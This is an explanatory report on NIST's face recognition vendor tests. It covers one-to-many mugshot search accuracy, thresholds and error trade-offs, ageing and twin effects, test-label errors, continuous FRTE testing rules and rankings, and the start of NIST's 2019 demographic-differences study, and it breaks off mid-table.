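The main collection held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. US police forces took the pictures, and NIST kept them hidden from developers. Smaller collections held 3.2 million webcam pictures from similar detention settings, 200,000 side views, and 2.5 million press and amateur photos. The press and amateur photos came from the internet, so developers may have had some of them, but they didn't know which ones NIST had picked.

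For people with several mugshots, NIST used the newest as the search photo and put earlier ones in the database, or gallery. Some galleries held only the latest of each person's earlier photos, and others held all of them. The galleries ranged from 640,000 to 12 million people. Against each one, NIST ran 154,549 searches for people who were in it (mate searches) and 331,254 for people it had deliberately left out (non-mate searches).

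### Why one accuracy figure misleads

NEC-2, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, searched a database containing all earlier photos of 12 million people. In 154,549 searches for people who were in the database, it failed to rank the right person first about 216 times, or 0.14% of the time.

NIST then set a threshold for each algorithm so that only one non-mate search in a thousand returned anybody, which is a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%. At that rate, NEC-3, the best of the nine algorithms on NIST's chart, missed 7.9% of the people it should have found, or about 12,200. Seven of the nine missed more than 10%.

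Most of the extra misses are people the software ranks first but with a low score. Suppose a man's only photo on file is twelve years old and scores 0.70 against his new one, while nobody else in the gallery scores above 0.65. With no threshold, he comes first on the list and the search succeeds, but a threshold of 0.75 leaves the list empty and the search fails, even though the scores are the same.

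The relevant figure depends on who reads the output. An investigator can look through fifty faces, but a passport office can't do that for every applicant. In NIST's example, an office with 10,000 applications a day might set its threshold for an FPIR of 2.4%. If no applicant were a fraud, this would produce 240 false alarms a day. Three reviewers, each handling ten cases an hour, would need eight hours to check them. "Lights-out" systems, in which a match triggers action with almost no human review, need a far lower FPIR.

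NIST also worked out how many faces an investigator can expect to examine. Let R be the longest list the reviewer will read, β the share of searches for people who are in the gallery, and CMC(r) the fraction of those searches that place the right person in the top r. If the reviewer stops on finding the right face, the expected number examined is

M(R) = R − β · [CMC(1) + CMC(2) + … + CMC(R − 1)]

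For an algorithm like NEC-2, every CMC value is very nearly 1, so with a list of fifty the formula gives about 50 − 49β, where β is the share of searches for people who are on file. If everyone searched for is on file, the reviewer looks at about one face per search. If only half are, the average is about 25, because the reviewer looks at all fifty faces whenever the person isn't on file. Better software can hardly reduce that average. The formula also assumes that the reviewer never picks the wrong face.

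### Why the miss rate climbs

NIST plotted the false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, against the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for the 12-million-person gallery. The miss rates are tiny at the right of the chart, where the threshold is zero, and rise steadily as the threshold goes up. NEC's curve stays fairly flat until the threshold is high enough that only about one non-mate search in 400 raises a false alarm. Above that threshold, the miss rate rises sharply. At the left of the chart, the low scores of some photos of the same person overlap with the very high scores of some photos of different people.

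#### Ageing and poor photos

To study ageing, NIST enrolled the earliest photo of each of 3.1 million adults, then searched with more than ten million photos of the same people taken up to 18 years later. The table gives miss rates for the shortest and longest gaps between photos.

| Algorithm | Rank 1, up to 2 years | Rank 1, 14 to 18 years | FPIR 0.1%, up to 2 years | FPIR 0.1%, 14 to 18 years |
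|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-2 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Microsoft-4 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 25.9% |
| Yitu-4 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 20.1% |
| Cogent-3 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 42.1% |

An investigator using Microsoft's algorithm would hardly notice that people had aged since their photos were taken, but an automatic system using it would miss a quarter of the people whose photos were oldest. Agencies can reduce the effect of ageing by taking new photos on a schedule, as passport offices do, but police forces photograph people only when they arrest them.

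These figures don't measure how quickly ageing makes faces harder to recognise, because the people photographed 18 years apart are not the same people as those photographed two years apart. NEC-2's rank-1 miss rate fell from 0.6% for gaps of 12 to 14 years to 0.4% for longer ones, a drop that ageing can't explain because it doesn't make faces easier to recognise. NIST notes that a proper estimate would have to follow the same people over time.

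Algorithms also do worse with poor photos. The webcam pictures were only 240 by 240 pixels, and many showed the face at an angle or against a bright background. With one false alarm allowed per hundred searches for people not in the gallery, the algorithm Microsoft-5 missed 1.2% of people when it searched with mugshots and 4.1% with webcam pictures. When NIST used press and amateur photos for both the searches and a separate gallery, its miss rate was 34.4%. The best algorithm listed for those photos, Yitu-4, missed 30.6%. A police force that used the mugshot result to predict the miss rate for street photos could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than twenty.

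#### Lookalikes, twins and double identities

The high scores between different people come partly from chance lookalikes, but a gallery of 12 million also contains relatives.

In one experiment, NIST added photos of 104 twins to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and then searched with photos of their siblings. A correct search would not return the twin in the gallery. Grother and colleagues found that five leading algorithms ranked that twin first in 99% to 100% of searches for identical twins and 64% to 68% for fraternal twins. Many of the fraternal pairs the software told apart were a brother and a sister. The false matches often scored high enough to pass even the strictest thresholds. NIST suggests that agencies mark twins in their databases and train staff to expect these errors.

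Twins make up about 3.3% of recent US births, and NIST estimates that the mugshot collection includes hundreds of thousands of them. A rough calculation shows why they could matter so much at the left of the curve. An FPIR of 0.1% allows only 331 false alarms in 331,254 searches. Suppose that one in fifty of the people searched for is a twin and that one in twenty of those twins has a sibling in the gallery. These proportions are invented but not extreme. They give about 330 searches, enough to reach that limit if every sibling matched. Getting below an FPIR of 0.1% would then require a threshold higher than the scores twins produce, which would also reject the many genuine matches that score no higher.

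Some of the apparent false positives were correct matches. If police booked the same man under two names, NIST's records listed him as two people, so a correct match between his photos counted as a false positive. Ten-finger fingerprint searches do not show the same sharp rise in misses, so the rise is not inevitable in biometrics.

### From one comparison to a whole database

A simple model links the errors of one-to-one comparison to those of searching. Suppose the software compares the search photo separately with each of N enrolled faces, and each comparison with a different person has the same independent chance of a false match, FMR. The chance that a single comparison goes right is 1 − FMR, and the chance that all N go right is (1 − FMR)ᴺ. A search produces a false positive whenever at least one goes wrong, so

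FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

When N × FMR is small, this is close to N × FMR, so doubling the database doubles the false alarms. The table is for a false match rate of one in a million, about the strictest setting that verification systems use.

| People enrolled | FPIR |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% |

A setting that would be very secure at a passport gate gives a false alarm in nearly two-thirds of searches of a million people.

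NIST ran the calculation in the other direction, at the point where NEC's curve starts to climb:

1. The gallery held 26.1 million photos, so 331,254 non-mate searches involved about 8.6 trillion comparisons.
2. An FPIR of 0.25% means that about 828 of those searches returned someone.
3. If each of them contained one false match, the FMR was 828 divided by 8.6 trillion, or about one in ten billion.

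This standard is ten thousand times stricter than one in a million, so the 7.9% miss rate looks less like a failure. It also means that nobody should use a vendor's one-to-one result to predict how well the product will search a national database, unless the vendor has measured false matches at this level.

#### Where the model breaks down

Some people are more prone to false matches than others, because they have a twin on file or a very common sort of face. The binomial model ignores this and assumes that false matches fall evenly on everyone. Take a million enrolled people and an average FMR of one in a million, but suppose that half the people searched for have an FMR of two in a million and the other half never produce a false match. The first half then get a false alarm in 86% of their searches, and the overall FPIR is 43% instead of the 63% given by the binomial model. The average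 number of wrong candidates per search, which NIST calls selectivity, is one in both cases. A reviewer who has to check every candidate therefore has the same amount of work, but all the false alarms fall on half of the people searched for. Shared national origin can also make faces more alike, which NIST took up in its 2019 report on demographic differences.

The model also fails when the software doesn't make N separate comparisons. Some products organise the gallery as an index or a tree and search only part of it. The fastest, from the German company Dermalog, searched 12 million faces in under a millisecond on a single processor core. Other products normalise their scores, as some did in FRVT 2002, and may aim to keep FPIR constant as the gallery grows. For these products, NIST's figure of one in ten billion has no strict meaning. Black-box testers can't see which method a product uses,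 so they have to measure its error rates at several gallery sizes.

NIST did this at five sizes. With no threshold, the miss rate grew very slowly and for most algorithms roughly followed a power law:

FNIR = a · Nᵇ

Here a is the formula's miss rate for a gallery of one person, and b measures how quickly misses increase with gallery size. As the gallery grew from 640,000 people to 12 million, with one photo of each, NEC-2's rank-1 miss rate rose from 0.26% to 0.31%. That corresponds to a b of about 0.06, so each doubling of the gallery adds about 4% to the number of misses. Microsoft-4's rate rose from 0.27% to 0.45%, which gives a b of 0.17 and about 13% more misses per doubling. In 2002, each doubling had added two or three percentage points to the best system's miss rate, far more than in 2018. For an agency choosing between products, the algorithm and the age of its photos matter more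 than the size of its database.

Extrapolating is less safe for an automatic system. If the software compares the searched photo with each gallery photo separately, enlarging the gallery doesn't change the right person's score. But false alarms increase, so the operator has to raise the threshold to hold FPIR steady, which causes more misses. At an FPIR of 0.1%, misses grew faster than the power law once the gallery passed three million people. NIST didn't know why, but suspected that large galleries contain more relatives of the people searched for.

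The number of photos per person can matter in the same way. NEC-3's miss rate at this setting was 7.9% when all earlier photos were on file and 5.8% when NIST enrolled one photo per person. The extra photos probably gave each search more chances of a false match and so required a higher threshold. Without a threshold, older photos helped, cutting NEC-2's rank-1 miss rate from 0.31% to 0.14%. A police force and a passport office could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions about keeping old photos if only one of them searches with a threshold.

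### Low error rates expose faults in the test

The best algorithms failed on only a few hundred searches, so NIST's staff could look at the failed searches individually. They examined 600 pairs of photos from searches in which one or both of the two leading algorithms had not placed the right person in the top fifty. About 35% of the pairs included a side view or a photo turned on its side, and about 20% included a very poor image. In about 30%, one photo showed a tattoo of a face. The remaining 15% or so clearly showed two different people recorded under one identity.

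No algorithm can correctly match a person to a photo of a tattoo or of somebody else. Such cases made up about 45% of the 600 failures, which were themselves 0.39% of all mate searches. They therefore accounted for about 0.18% of all mate searches, and NIST treated this as the lowest miss rate an algorithm could legitimately achieve when the gallery held one photo per person. Microsoft-4's lowest miss rate in such a gallery was also 0.18%, so the labels were not accurate enough to measure any further improvement.

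With 154,549 searches and an observed miss rate of 0.2%, NIST could be 99% confident that the true rate was no higher than 0.228%. Sampling error was therefore a few hundredths of a percentage point, and faulty records accounted for nearly all of the observed misses, so running more searches would not have helped. Earlier testers had worried mainly about having too few faces, but by 2018 the bigger problem was knowing who was in each photo.

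NIST reported both raw and corrected rates. In the 2018 report the correction for single-photo galleries was simply to subtract 0.18 points. In 2019 NIST instead removed the known faulty images, including side views, which some algorithms can match. These are the corrected rank-1 miss rates with 12 million people enrolled:

| Algorithm | Photos on file | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-2 | All earlier photos | 0.14% | 0.12% |
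| NEC-2 | Latest only | 0.31% | 0.13% |
| Microsoft-5 | All earlier photos | 0.25% | 0.24% |
| Microsoft-5 | Latest only | 0.52% | 0.37% |

Keeping all of a person's photos more than halves NEC-2's misses in the raw figures but makes almost no difference in the corrected ones. This suggests that the extra photos helped NEC-2 mainly by giving it an alternative when the latest record was faulty. For Microsoft-5, some of the benefit remains after the correction. The correction hardly matters at a strict threshold, since it lowered Microsoft-4's miss rate at an FPIR of 0.1% only from 15.8% to 15.6%.

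The corrected rate is the better measure of an algorithm, but a police force should probably expect something closer to the raw rate or worse. Its files will contain photos of tattoos, sideways photos and clerical mistakes, and NIST advises users to add an allowance for these to every miss rate in the report. Correcting a test by examining only the leading algorithms' failures also carries some risk, because the corrections may favor those algorithms over others.

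False positives were harder to clean up. NIST took the thousand highest-scoring non-mate pairs from each of three algorithms, which came to 1,839 different pairs. Staff found it very hard to tell whether a pair showed twins, unrelated lookalikes or one person under two names. They removed only 57 clear mistakes, including 14 tattoos, 12 cases of the same photo filed under two identities, and six T-shirts showing Bob Marley or Che Guevara.

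That left nearly 1,800 doubtful pairs, but an FPIR of 0.1% permits only 331 false alarms. The left end of the curve therefore depends largely on pairs that nobody could classify. If some of these pairs show the same person, the thresholds were higher than necessary, and 7.9% is too high an estimate of how often the software would fail. NIST did not estimate how large the overestimate might be.

NIST kept cleaning the test set after 2019. By February 2021, it had removed side views, tattoos, faces on T-shirts and photos of pictures on walls, and the miss rates of all algorithms fell as a result. A buyer comparing an old report with a new one could easily mistake the drop for technical progress.

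I think this is some of the best evidence so far that practical testing can build measurement science.

NIST's method of inspecting failures, estimating a floor and publishing both rates would work for any test with imperfect labels, whereas a ranking of 203 algorithms goes out of date within months. Some of NIST's metrics also went into ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for biometric testing.

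### Gains from 2010 to 2018

Progress was slow at first. NIST announced in 2014 that accuracy had improved by up to 30% between its 2010 and 2013 tests, but only NEC improved that much. Other developers in both tests cut their errors by about 10%.

To measure progress since its 2013 test, NIST rebuilt that test's photo set, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people, and ran the new algorithms on it. Using the same photos avoided the problem that spoiled comparisons between the early tests, when the photos changed along with the algorithms.

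| Measure | Best miss rate, October 2013 | Best miss rate, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Missed at an FPIR of 0.1% | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Misses fell by a factor of about twenty in searches that rank candidates for an investigator, and about six in automatic searches that apply a threshold. At least 28 developers beat the best rank-based result of 2013, but only about 19 beat the best threshold-based result. NIST suspects that developers had concentrated on ranking because published research usually reports rank-based results, which would mean that the choice of metric had shaped the software.

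NIST's 2019 report describes error rates as about 100 times lower than in 2010. The repeated test supports a fall of roughly 25-fold by June 2018, so the larger figure presumably includes later algorithms and corrected labels. Between June and October 2018, NEC's best rank-1 miss rate on the 12-million-person gallery fell from 3.20% to 0.31%, while Microsoft's rose slightly, from 0.45% to 0.52%. Developers told NIST that the gains since 2013 came from neural networks. The test gave them feedback and a reason to compete, but without a comparison group, it can't show how much either contributed.

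The gap between good and bad products stayed wide. In the same test, some algorithms had rank-1 miss rates near 0.1%, while the worst missed about half the people they searched for.

### Results since then

ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (July 2024) reported a miss rate for NEC of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1%. If the mugshots are comparable, that is nearly forty times lower than NEC's 5.8% in 2018, and most of the gap between investigation and automatic identification has closed. The cleaner test set would account for part of the drop.

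Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that by April 2025, NEC had the lowest error rate on the gallery of 12 million mugshots, at 0.07%. That would be half of NEC-2's raw figure from 2018 if it is a rank-1 rate, and a far larger improvement if it was measured at a strict threshold.

The lead changed again in August 2026, when the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest one-to-many evaluation. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) lists IDEMIA first in every mugshot search, including the one with 12 million people, and reports over 40% fewer errors on visa photos than the company's 2025 entry made. If NIST has kept the same photos and scoring, IDEMIA's error rate on the largest mugshot gallery should be no higher than NEC's 0.07%.

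Differences this small give a buyer little reason to prefer one leading product to another. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the accuracy gaps are narrowing and that vendors now compete on scalability, side views and real-world performance. A month later an American newcomer, TrueSight Laboratories, climbed high on the leaderboard, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026). *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that since October 2026 new entrants have had to meet a minimum standard in one-to-one verification before NIST will test their searches.

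## Continuous testing since 2017

NIST ran its early vendor tests every two to four years. A developer who finished a better algorithm just after one test could wait that long for the next, and buyers often had to rely on results for versions that companies no longer sold. As the software improved faster, companies began asking for more frequent tests, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*. In February 2017 NIST opened a verification test with no closing date. NIST reasoned that an open test fits development schedules better, according to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*.

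NIST took the format from MINEX III, its test of fingerprint software. Fingerprint testers had earlier borrowed from face recognition, reusing the framework built for FRVT 2002.

Tests of database search became continuous later. The 2018 test had three rounds, and in June 2019 NIST began accepting search algorithms at any time. Some tests still have deadlines. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) scheduled two submission windows of about two months each.

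The open format drew far more entrants. FRVT 2006 attracted 22 organisations. *FRVT 1:1 Verification*, a page by the entrant Neurotechnology, counts 702 submissions from 255 providers by March 2023. NIST published sixteen editions of its verification report between June 2017 and March 2020, about one every two months.

### From agreement to report card

Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, opened the test to any organisation in the world, free of charge, and accepted prototypes as well as finished products. A submission goes through these steps:

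1. The developer signs a form such as NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) and posts the paper original with business cards attached. NIST doesn't accept anonymous entries.
2. The developer compiles its algorithm into a Linux library that follows NIST's published interface. One function turns a photo into a template, which is the stored form of the face's features. Another compares two templates and returns a similarity score.
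3. The developer runs the library on a set of validation photos, then encrypts the software and sends it to NIST with the results.
4. NIST runs the library on the same validation photos and checks that it produces identical templates and scores.
5. NIST times the software and sends it back if it is too slow.
6. NIST runs the library on the hidden photos, dividing the work among many machines.
7. Scripts turn the scores into an updated report, a leaderboard and a report card for the algorithm, and NIST publishes them under the developer's name.

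Compiled software can behave differently on another computer, and validation checks for this. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that this is its only purpose, and that the validation photos may not resemble the test photos. A developer whose software fails validation can fix it or ask NIST to continue anyway.

The time limits also affect what the test measures, since a developer could gain accuracy by making its software slower. NIST has adjusted the limits, according to the revision history in *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023). In 2020 it raised the limit for extracting features from 1 second to 1.5 seconds per photo. In 2021 it cut the limit for comparing two templates from 5 milliseconds to 0.1. A billion comparisons would take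 one processor core 58 days at the old limit and 28 hours at the new one.

### What the rules prevent

Software that learned during the test could improve as it saw more of the hidden photos. The score for a pair would then depend on which photos came before it, and testers could no longer recompute results from any part of the score matrix, as they had been doing since FERET. NIST therefore requires the software to give the same output for the same input every time, and checks that it does. The 2017 plan still included a time limit for a training step on 6,000 images, but by 2019 NIST had banned any adaptation to its data, on the grounds that customers almost always use the software as shipped.

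NIST also bars the software from contacting a server, since it could then send photos out or get outside help. If NIST detects an attempt, it will stop all of that organisation's tests and delete its reports.

A company that tests its own product can withhold bad results. Under the NIST agreement, a developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software. After that, NIST publishes all the results with the organisation's name.

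This protection has a gap because the main results pages list only each developer's two newest algorithms. A developer that submits every four months can push a poor result off the list in eight months, although the result stays in the archive. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can also remove an algorithm from the list that is more accurate than the newer ones that replaced it.

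#### Limiting the number of attempts

Hidden photos become less useful each time a developer sees a score and tries again. NIST announced a minimum interval of 120 days between submissions, changed it to three months in September 2017, and had lengthened it to four months by November 2019. According to the FAQ, the interval is meant to slow down tuning to the test data and save computing time.

An invented example shows how much luck alone can do. A developer has many versions of an algorithm, all with a true false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.30%, and a test with 100,000 independent same-person pairs. The standard error of each measured rate is

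√(0.003 × 0.997 / 100,000) ≈ 0.017 percentage points

If the developer reports only its best score, the expected result depends on the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Expected best FNMR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300% |
| 3 (one year at NIST) | 0.285% |
| 30 (ten years at NIST) | 0.265% |
| 1,000 | 0.244% |

With a thousand attempts, which is easy on a public benchmark, the error rate seems to fall by almost a fifth even though the software is no better. The table assumes that each version's errors are independent, but NIST runs every version on the same photos, so their errors overlap and luck would lower the measured error rate by less than the table shows.

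A company could get around the limit by entering under several names. NIST makes this harder, but far from impossible, by requiring an email address at the organisation and more than a trivial presence on the web.

### Do developers tune to the test anyway?

Patrick Grother, who runs the tests at NIST, told Route Fifty that hidden data is the "gold standard" because it reduces the opportunities to cheat. Developers can still tune their software to the tests to some extent, but not all such tuning is cheating. Exploiting quirks in NIST's particular photos would help only the developer, while improving the software on mugshots in general would also help any police force that bought it.

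NIST makes the second kind of tuning easy. The interface includes labels for image types such as mugshots so that an algorithm can adjust its processing. NIST also tells developers in its FAQ where to find similar photos, including a public sample of mugshots.

There is little public evidence on tuning. Rank One, an American developer now called ROC, wrote on its blog that a new version of its software had halved errors on its own test sets, which it considered close to its customers' uses, but had improved less on NIST's "wild" photos (unposed pictures by amateurs and professionals). It said it had already made changes for the next version that should improve results on NIST's set. The company was clearly working to do better on the test. But the changes may have helped on all photos of that sort, so the post isn't evidence that the company fitted its software to NIST's own pictures.

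New photos are a better check, since an algorithm tuned to the old ones should drop in the rankings. In July 2025, Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported that QazSmartVision led several categories, with Viante, Paravision and Innovatrics also near the top. NIST then closed the tests until September 8 to upgrade its computers and bring in new datasets. All four companies were still among the most accurate in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

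This is weak evidence against heavy tuning. It would be stronger if the comparison used the same algorithms on old and new photos, because companies can submit new versions after a change. The leaderboard also kept the same category names and may have kept many of the photos in those categories.

Developers may also tune their algorithms to whichever measure researchers usually publish, as NIST suspected after the 2018 search test. They can do this without knowing anything about the hidden photos.

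### Changing the test while it runs

An always-open test has to change while people are using its results. The change log in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) covers about a year of these changes. In early 2019 NIST replaced the mugshots it had used since 2017 with a set drawn from the 2018 search test. The new set had more accurate identity labels, so measured false non-match rates fell substantially even though the software had not changed. It also covered 17 years, which let NIST study ageing better. NIST also corrected labels in the wild set and stopped accepting algorithms that needed graphics processors.

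That summer NIST added a harder comparison, between good visa-style portraits and webcam pictures from border crossings, many of which were badly lit or taken at an angle. The following winter it found a bug in its own software that had made some algorithms look slower than they were, and published corrected times.

Repairing a test set can also reverse a finding. In the 2018 search test, algorithms missed fewer people when the database held all of a person's earlier photos instead of only the latest. NIST (2021) reports that after it cleaned the test set, searching only the latest photos was more accurate than searching all of them. An agency that had decided to keep every old photo because of the earlier figures would have had reason to reconsider.

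NIST keeps old editions online and normally runs each developer's two newest algorithms on any new dataset, so buyers can compare current products fairly. Progress over many years is harder to follow because NIST doesn't usually run retired algorithms on the new photos. Tracking it takes a special effort, like the rebuilding of the 2013 photo set for the 2018 test.

#### Several faces in one photo

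Until February 2022, an algorithm had to choose one face when a photo contained several. NIST's *Accuracy Consequences of Recognizing Multiple Faces in a Single Image* gives an example in which two photos both include a man called Patrick. If the algorithm picks Patrick in the first photo and another person, Mei, in the second, it returns a score of 0.1 and fails to match him.

Under the new interface, the software can return a template for every face it finds. NIST compares each face in the first photo with each face in the second and keeps the highest score. The two images of Patrick's face score 0.9, so the photos now match, and FNMR falls.

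The same procedure creates more false matches. In NIST's other example, one photo shows Patrick and Yao, and another shows Tom and Sam. Three of the four comparisons score 0.3 or less, but Yao and Sam score 0.8, and NIST keeps that score. If the software finds n faces in one photo and m in the other, and each comparison has an independent chance f of a false match, the chance for the pair of photos is

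1 − (1 − f)ⁿᵐ ≈ n · m · f

With two faces in each image, the false match rate (FMR) is about four times as high because there are four pairs of faces to compare. Database searches also produce more false matches as the number of comparisons grows. To bring the FMR back down to one in a million, NIST has to raise the threshold, which increases the false non-match rate (FNMR) again.

The net effect depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms give high scores to any two blurred faces, so a few blurred bystanders can force the threshold up for everyone. NIST regards this as a fault in the software, which should either ignore such faces or allow for how little information they contain. That seems fair, but the change also altered what the error rates measure. A false match can now involve any two faces in a pair of photos, rather than only two chosen faces, so results from before and after the change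 are not strictly comparable, even at the same FMR.

#### New names and closures

In 2023 NIST added iris recognition to the verification interface and gave FRTE its present name. It moved tests that analyse images, such as tests of photo quality, into a separate series, the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE). According to NIST, the procedures for taking part did not change.

NIST's continuous testing has been interrupted at times. NIST closed all four tracks to new algorithms in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the 2025 upgrade halted FRTE, FATE and the iris tests together. During a closure, developers can't get new algorithms scored, and buyers have to rely on results that are slowly going out of date.

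### What a rank is worth

Brian Martin, a research director at the French company IDEMIA, told Route Fifty that the tests make everyone compete and that face recognition would probably be less advanced without them. IDEMIA advertises its results, so it has an interest in the tests' prestige, but companies do have a clear incentive to compete, because even a small one can get an independent score for free and appear beside the largest firms.

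A developer's gain from a given improvement depends on how NIST sorts the list. In July 2019 NIST began ordering algorithms by their average rank across several datasets, to reward broad accuracy over one good result. By September the formula used four FNMRs: visa photos and visa-to-border comparisons at an FMR of one in a million, and wild photos and mugshots taken many years apart at one in 100,000. By 2023 NIST sorted mainly by the visa-to-border comparison alone, as one vendor pointed out in Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders*.

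When algorithms are ordered by their average rank across datasets, new entrants can reverse the order of two existing algorithms. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B on three datasets and B beats A on a fourth. With no other entrants, A's ranks are 1, 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 5, and B's are 2, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. Three new algorithms then do worse than both on the first three datasets but rank between B and A on the fourth. A's total rises to 8 while B's stays at 7, so B takes the lead although neither algorithm has changed. Sorting by a single dataset avoids this, but gives developers a reason to concentrate on that dataset.

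An algorithm's rank also varies with the kind of photo. In July 2025 Paravision came second on mugshots and third at matching visa photos to faces turned at least 45 degrees, but missed the top ten in two of the eight categories. The Entrust algorithm that Biometric Update placed 178th on visa-to-border comparisons in January 2026 came 131st when NIST compared border photos with pictures from unattended kiosks. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that leaders were still changing across the benchmarks in September.

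A low rank doesn't necessarily mean a bad product. In March 2026, the best placing for Iris ID, a newcomer, was 112th, for comparisons between border photos. Its FNMR there was 1.08% at an FMR of one in a million, so it failed to match about one genuine pair in 93. Someone planning staff for a row of border gates would find that error rate far more useful than the rank.

#### How vendors use the results

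With so many categories, most good developers can find one in which they do well. ROC (2025) announced that it was the top American vendor and the top Western vendor for investigative search. Two months earlier, Paravision had claimed the best overall result of any company from the Americas or Europe. Both claims could be true, since they covered different measures and dates. Innovatrics highlighted its results in two search categories and charted them against "selected" competitors.

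A developer's rank can also look better when the total includes retired algorithms. Neurotechnology placed itself in the top 3% of the 702 verification submissions. NIST lists at most two current algorithms per developer, so the 255 developers could have had no more than 510, and at least 192 of the submissions in that total were retired versions.

Participants who use their NIST results must include a statement that the results are not an endorsement. Grother and colleagues also state in the verification report that naming a product does not imply that it is the best available for the purpose. The Innovatrics page carries a slightly altered version of the required disclaimer, below a chart that most readers will still take as a recommendation.

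#### No certificate

NIST does not certify face recognition products. It publishes error rates and leaves each buyer to decide what is good enough, which makes sense because a phone and a national watchlist need very different thresholds. A contract that required only that NIST had tested the software would set a weak standard, because the worst algorithm on the list also meets it.

The closest thing to a pass mark is the entry requirement for the search track. In its 2019 search report, NIST already expected developers to show high accuracy in verification before it would test their search algorithms. Singal reports that NIST has set an explicit minimum for new participants since October 2026. TrueSight Laboratories, the newcomer that rose in the search rankings in September, had already made an impressive debut in verification.

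The bar is a sensible way to save machine time, since it avoids searching millions of faces with very inaccurate algorithms. But a buyer can't conclude from a pass that an algorithm is ready for a national database, which needs a false match rate far below the one in a million used on the verification leaderboard.

A good result also doesn't guarantee that a customer will get the same software. The agreement allows developers to submit algorithms they don't sell or use in any working system. NIST identifies each submission by the developer's name and a three-digit number, so a buyer can ask the vendor which submission, if any, is in the product.

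## The 2019 report on demographic differences

An algorithm's overall error rate is an average over everyone in the test photos, so it can hide large differences between groups. FRVT 2002 had compared groups by sex and age, but it counted only failures to find the right person. In December 2019 NIST published a much larger study, Interagency Report 8280, in which Grother and colleagues measured both missed matches and false matches by sex, age, and race or country of birth. NIST called it the first report to quantify differences between groups in one-to-many searches.

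### What prompted it

By 2019 more organisations were using face recognition, and more people were saying it was biased. Grother and colleagues trace the debate to work at two universities. At Georgetown University's law school, Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle had written *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a report on American police forces' use of the technology. It described where bias could enter a system, how that bias could affect people in police searches, and what regulators might do about it.

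Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later joined by Inioluwa Raji, had tested commercial online services that guess a person's sex from one photo. Two of the algorithms gave the wrong answer for almost 35% of black women. Many people cited this as proof that face recognition was inaccurate, but NIST objected that the MIT studies had tested classification, not recognition. Software that gets a woman's sex wrong can still correctly match two photos of her.

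Grother and colleagues at NIST still treat the MIT work as a warning that group membership can strongly affect software that processes faces, and that some developers' products are much worse than others. IBM, whose classifier had done badly, produced a better one. Its researchers also reported that skin type alone had little effect on the classifier's decisions, and underexposed photos of dark-skinned people became a suspected cause of the errors. Lighting also had an effect in NIST's own results.

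### Photographs from four government collections

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. NIST obtained the photos from the FBI, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Every collection recorded age and sex, but only the mugshots recorded race.

| Collection | Other group label | Photo quality |
|---|---|---|
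| US police mugshots | Race | Good |
| Applications for immigration benefits | Country of birth | Good |
| Visa applications | Country of birth | Good |
| Border crossings into the US | Country of birth | Poorer, because officers have little time and the lighting varies |

For the three collections without race labels, NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for race. It limited the analysis to 24 countries in seven regions that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration, so that birthplace would give some indication of ancestry. The substitute is rough, and would work badly for someone born in the United States or Brazil. But a border agency knows where travellers were born, so error rates by country are useful to it in their own right.

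The report came with more than 1,200 pages of charts, usually one for each algorithm. Grother and colleagues declined to average the results across algorithms, saying that would be like averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A buyer normally installs one algorithm and needs to know how that one behaves.

### One threshold for everyone

Installed systems nearly always use one threshold for everyone, so NIST fixed a threshold for each algorithm and measured each group's false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) at that threshold. For the immigration photos, it set each algorithm's threshold to the value that gave an FMR of 0.003% on 93 million mugshot comparisons.

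Many academic studies had instead set the same FMR for every group and compared the groups by their FNMR. The problem is that this in effect gives each group its own threshold. In an invented example, a tester has a million different-person pairs and 10,000 same-person pairs from each of two groups, X and Y. At a threshold of 0.80, the software makes 10 false matches in group X and 1,000 in group Y. To give both groups the same FMR, the tester has to raise the threshold for group Y to 0.88.

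| Method | FMR, group X | FMR, group Y | FNMR, group X | FNMR, group Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for everyone | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
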